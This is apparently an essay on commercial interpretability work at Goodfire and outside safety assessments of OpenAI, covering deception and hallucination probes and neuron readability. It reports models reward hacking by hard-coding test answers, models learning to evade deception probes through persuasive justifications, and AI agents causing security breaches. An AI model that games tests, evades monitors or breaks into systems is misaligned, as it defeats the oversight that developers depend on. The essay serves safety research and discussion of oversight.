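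Developers have an obvious use for this. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts in a recent investigation of security incidents. If each were only 2,000 tokens long, that would be nearly a trillion tokens, far too many for people to read, and having a second large model read them would be very expensive. A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activity that the model has already computed. The commercial need for cheap monitoring here coincides almost exactly with a question about hidden misconduct, which is how Goodfire's founders said the business would work.

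How developers respond to an alarm also matters. Goodfire suggests stopping a run when the probe detects cheating, or using the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks and repairing them before further training. Repairing a task removes the reason to cheat, but stopping a run can be riskier. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training runs, the probe catches 90 of them, and the developer stops those before they earn a reward. The other 10 still earn one, so the model learns from the cheating that the probe can't detect. The effect is similar to training against the probe, even though the developer didn't intend it.

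### Training a model on its own internal signals

Goodfire did deliberately train a model on a monitor's signal in *Features as Rewards*, its February 2026 paper on hallucinations. It built probes to flag claims that a model was probably making up. It then used the probes' output as the reward in reinforcement learning, to teach Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, to correct or withdraw such claims. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original when the probes also ran alongside it. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

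A probe can raise fewer alarms after training even if the model still gives as many false answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and the probe catches 80 of the false ones. After training, it catches only 20. If it still catches four in five, then 25 false answers remain and the training worked very well. But the developer would also see 20 alarms if there were still 100 false answers and 80 of them were now in a form that the probe misses.

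Researchers can measure how often a hallucination probe fails by checking the model's claims against the facts. To do the same for a deception probe, they would need an independent way to tell when the model is deceiving them, and if they had one, they would have less need for the probe. An accurate failure rate is therefore easier to get for hallucinations, where training on the probe is also less dangerous.

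A model could evade a probe in two ways. Its internal activity could change so that the same false sentence no longer triggers the probe, or it could write different false sentences that don't trigger it. Goodfire's reply mainly addresses the first. Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text written by the model in training. The copy does not change during training, so the trained model can lower its score only by changing its text.

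Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tested both possibilities in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They trained models on coding tasks where the models tended to cheat by writing in the answers to the tests, and penalized them when a probe flagged deception. Some models learned to add a justification for the cheat that kept the probe from flagging it. The models' internal activity also drifted away from what the probe had learned to recognize, with or without the penalty. When the researchers combined a large penalty with a strong limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, some models became honest.

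These results support part of Goodfire's case. A frozen copy should deal with the drift, and training against a probe does not always teach a model to evade it. But a frozen copy offers no protection against a persuasive justification, because the justification is in the text the copy reads. The copy will also be worse at reading that text than the model it supervises once that model has improved, so the defense may be weakest in the systems that matter most. Further experiments could show when it is safe to train on a deception probe, but a customer who only wants fewer false answers has no reason to pay for them.

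### Cammarata's readable neurons

Nick Cammarata wrote his October 2026 essay on readable neurons without a customer asking for it. Researchers had developed sparse autoencoders largely because they thought single neurons mixed too many concepts to read directly. Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and later became pessimistic about it, now thinks researchers often misread what the neurons were doing. If he is right, the field has spent years building ways to translate neurons that were already fairly readable.

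The V-shaped explanation of the car-and-cat neuron comes from an old image model, so evidence from language models is more important. testingthewaters, a LessWrong writer, summarizes three findings that Goodfire published on language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons appeared to respond to one kind of context for one reason. Written explanations of the neurons, generated by a program, could predict when they would respond.

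The last finding is the most relevant, because an explanation should predict new activity. The first is weaker than it looks, because a small rise in average loss can hide a large failure on rare text. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and removing the weak activations adds 10 to the loss on one passage in 10,000. The average rises by only 0.001, or 0.05%. If a model deceives people only rarely, the activity behind the deception could be among the weak activations that seem not to matter.

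testingthewaters therefore asks which texts Goodfire used, and would like to see the explanations tried on jailbreaks, gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and the special instructions that developers emphasize in training. The post proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict a model's behavior better than just reading the prompt. It also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for models with secret designs.

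Another critic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that he did not know how much combinations of neurons matter. This gap is serious because even if a model had one readable neuron for "test" and another for "hide", researchers would still need to know what happens when both are active.

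The essay is fundamental research that Goodfire paid for and published while also serving customers, so customer work has not yet driven such research out of the company. The research may also have had commercial value. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire, so it seems to have attracted a possible buyer. Stine had argued for a similar benefit at DuPont, where he said pure science would improve the company's prestige and attract good chemists.

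### When AI developers became the customers

The talks followed a difficult summer for OpenAI, whose staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, over four times what investors had valued it at in February. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report, Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

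The incidents gave an AI developer an urgent reason to want explanations. The company could treat its agents' strange behavior as a research topic until they broke into someone else's systems, and then it needed to know why. Goodfire's plan requires demand for interpretability to grow this way, which is worrying because the harm comes before the research.

The incidents also changed what outside testers asked for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic said it would set up a program for this, and in September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

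The four assessments that OpenAI announced in November address nearly the same issues as the five questions. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it has already happened inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation. Goodfire will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs.

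In principle, the assessors can get material that outsiders almost never see. The OpenAI terms Mowshowitz quotes cover source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Studying how training produces goals requires those checkpoints, because a finished model shows only the end of the process. OpenAI gives each assessor what it thinks the assessment requires.

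Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

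Transluce says its own pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent, but could reject them only for reasons such as security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the foundation's safety committee, and it will report which of its requests OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan to run a broader assessment in early 2027.

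Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion, which would mean that OpenAI had invited the right question but withheld what Apollo needed to answer it.

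METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR, like Transluce, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. These groups stay unpaid to protect their independence, which a paying customer could threaten even without making explicit demands. Developers do want the assessments, but their demand does not necessarily produce revenue that could support a laboratory, so someone else has to pay Transluce's and METR's staff.

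Goodfire's part is closer to contract work. A contractor who finds the cause of a problem and sees the client fix it may do more good than an evaluator who writes a critical report. But Goodfire would be in a difficult position if it found something embarrassing, because OpenAI has considered buying it and Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, owns part of it. OpenAI's rules for the program cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, which is prudent given these ties.

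### What outsiders get to read

An explanation that stays inside OpenAI doesn't help other developers, which is the problem Arrow described. But the terms for publishing the assessments are better than an ordinary contract's. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the report.

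In September, OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, in one of which it asks for time to fix a problem before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers give software companies similar notice so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is repaired. This custom suits alignment less well, because a developer can close a security hole in days, but nobody knows how long it would take to stop a model from hiding its intentions. In the meantime, other developers may be training models with the same fault.

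Goodfire has published more than McGrath's admission about holding work back might suggest. It published its work for Rakuten and Prima Mente, its method for training on probes, the neuron findings, and the reward-hacking study, a full paper with eighteen authors. The work it withholds is from intentional design, the part of its research that deals most directly with training models on internal signals. Outsiders can't tell how much of this secrecy is due to safety and how much is due to competition.

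The largest companies publish selectively too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025 to compare Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. The companies' papers were increasingly about alignment and testing models before release, while their attention to deployment problems such as bias declined. If customers were pulling research toward products, the companies should have increasingly published about problems that arise in use. The study found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, hallucinations, and features that make products persuasive or addictive.

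This complicates the charge of drift. A customer who pays to reduce hallucinations is funding work on a problem that the largest companies have neglected, and Goodfire's paper on it fills part of that gap. But training a chatbot to follow instructions and please its users can also count as alignment, and companies do that to make a product that sells. A count of alignment papers therefore can't show how many deal with deception or with how models acquire goals.

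The companies may also know far more about deployment than they publish. They have the records of how people use their products, and a paper showing that a chatbot misleads patients or keeps teenagers up at night could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on deployed systems. Until that happens, outsiders won't know how much companies learn from their customers but don't publish.
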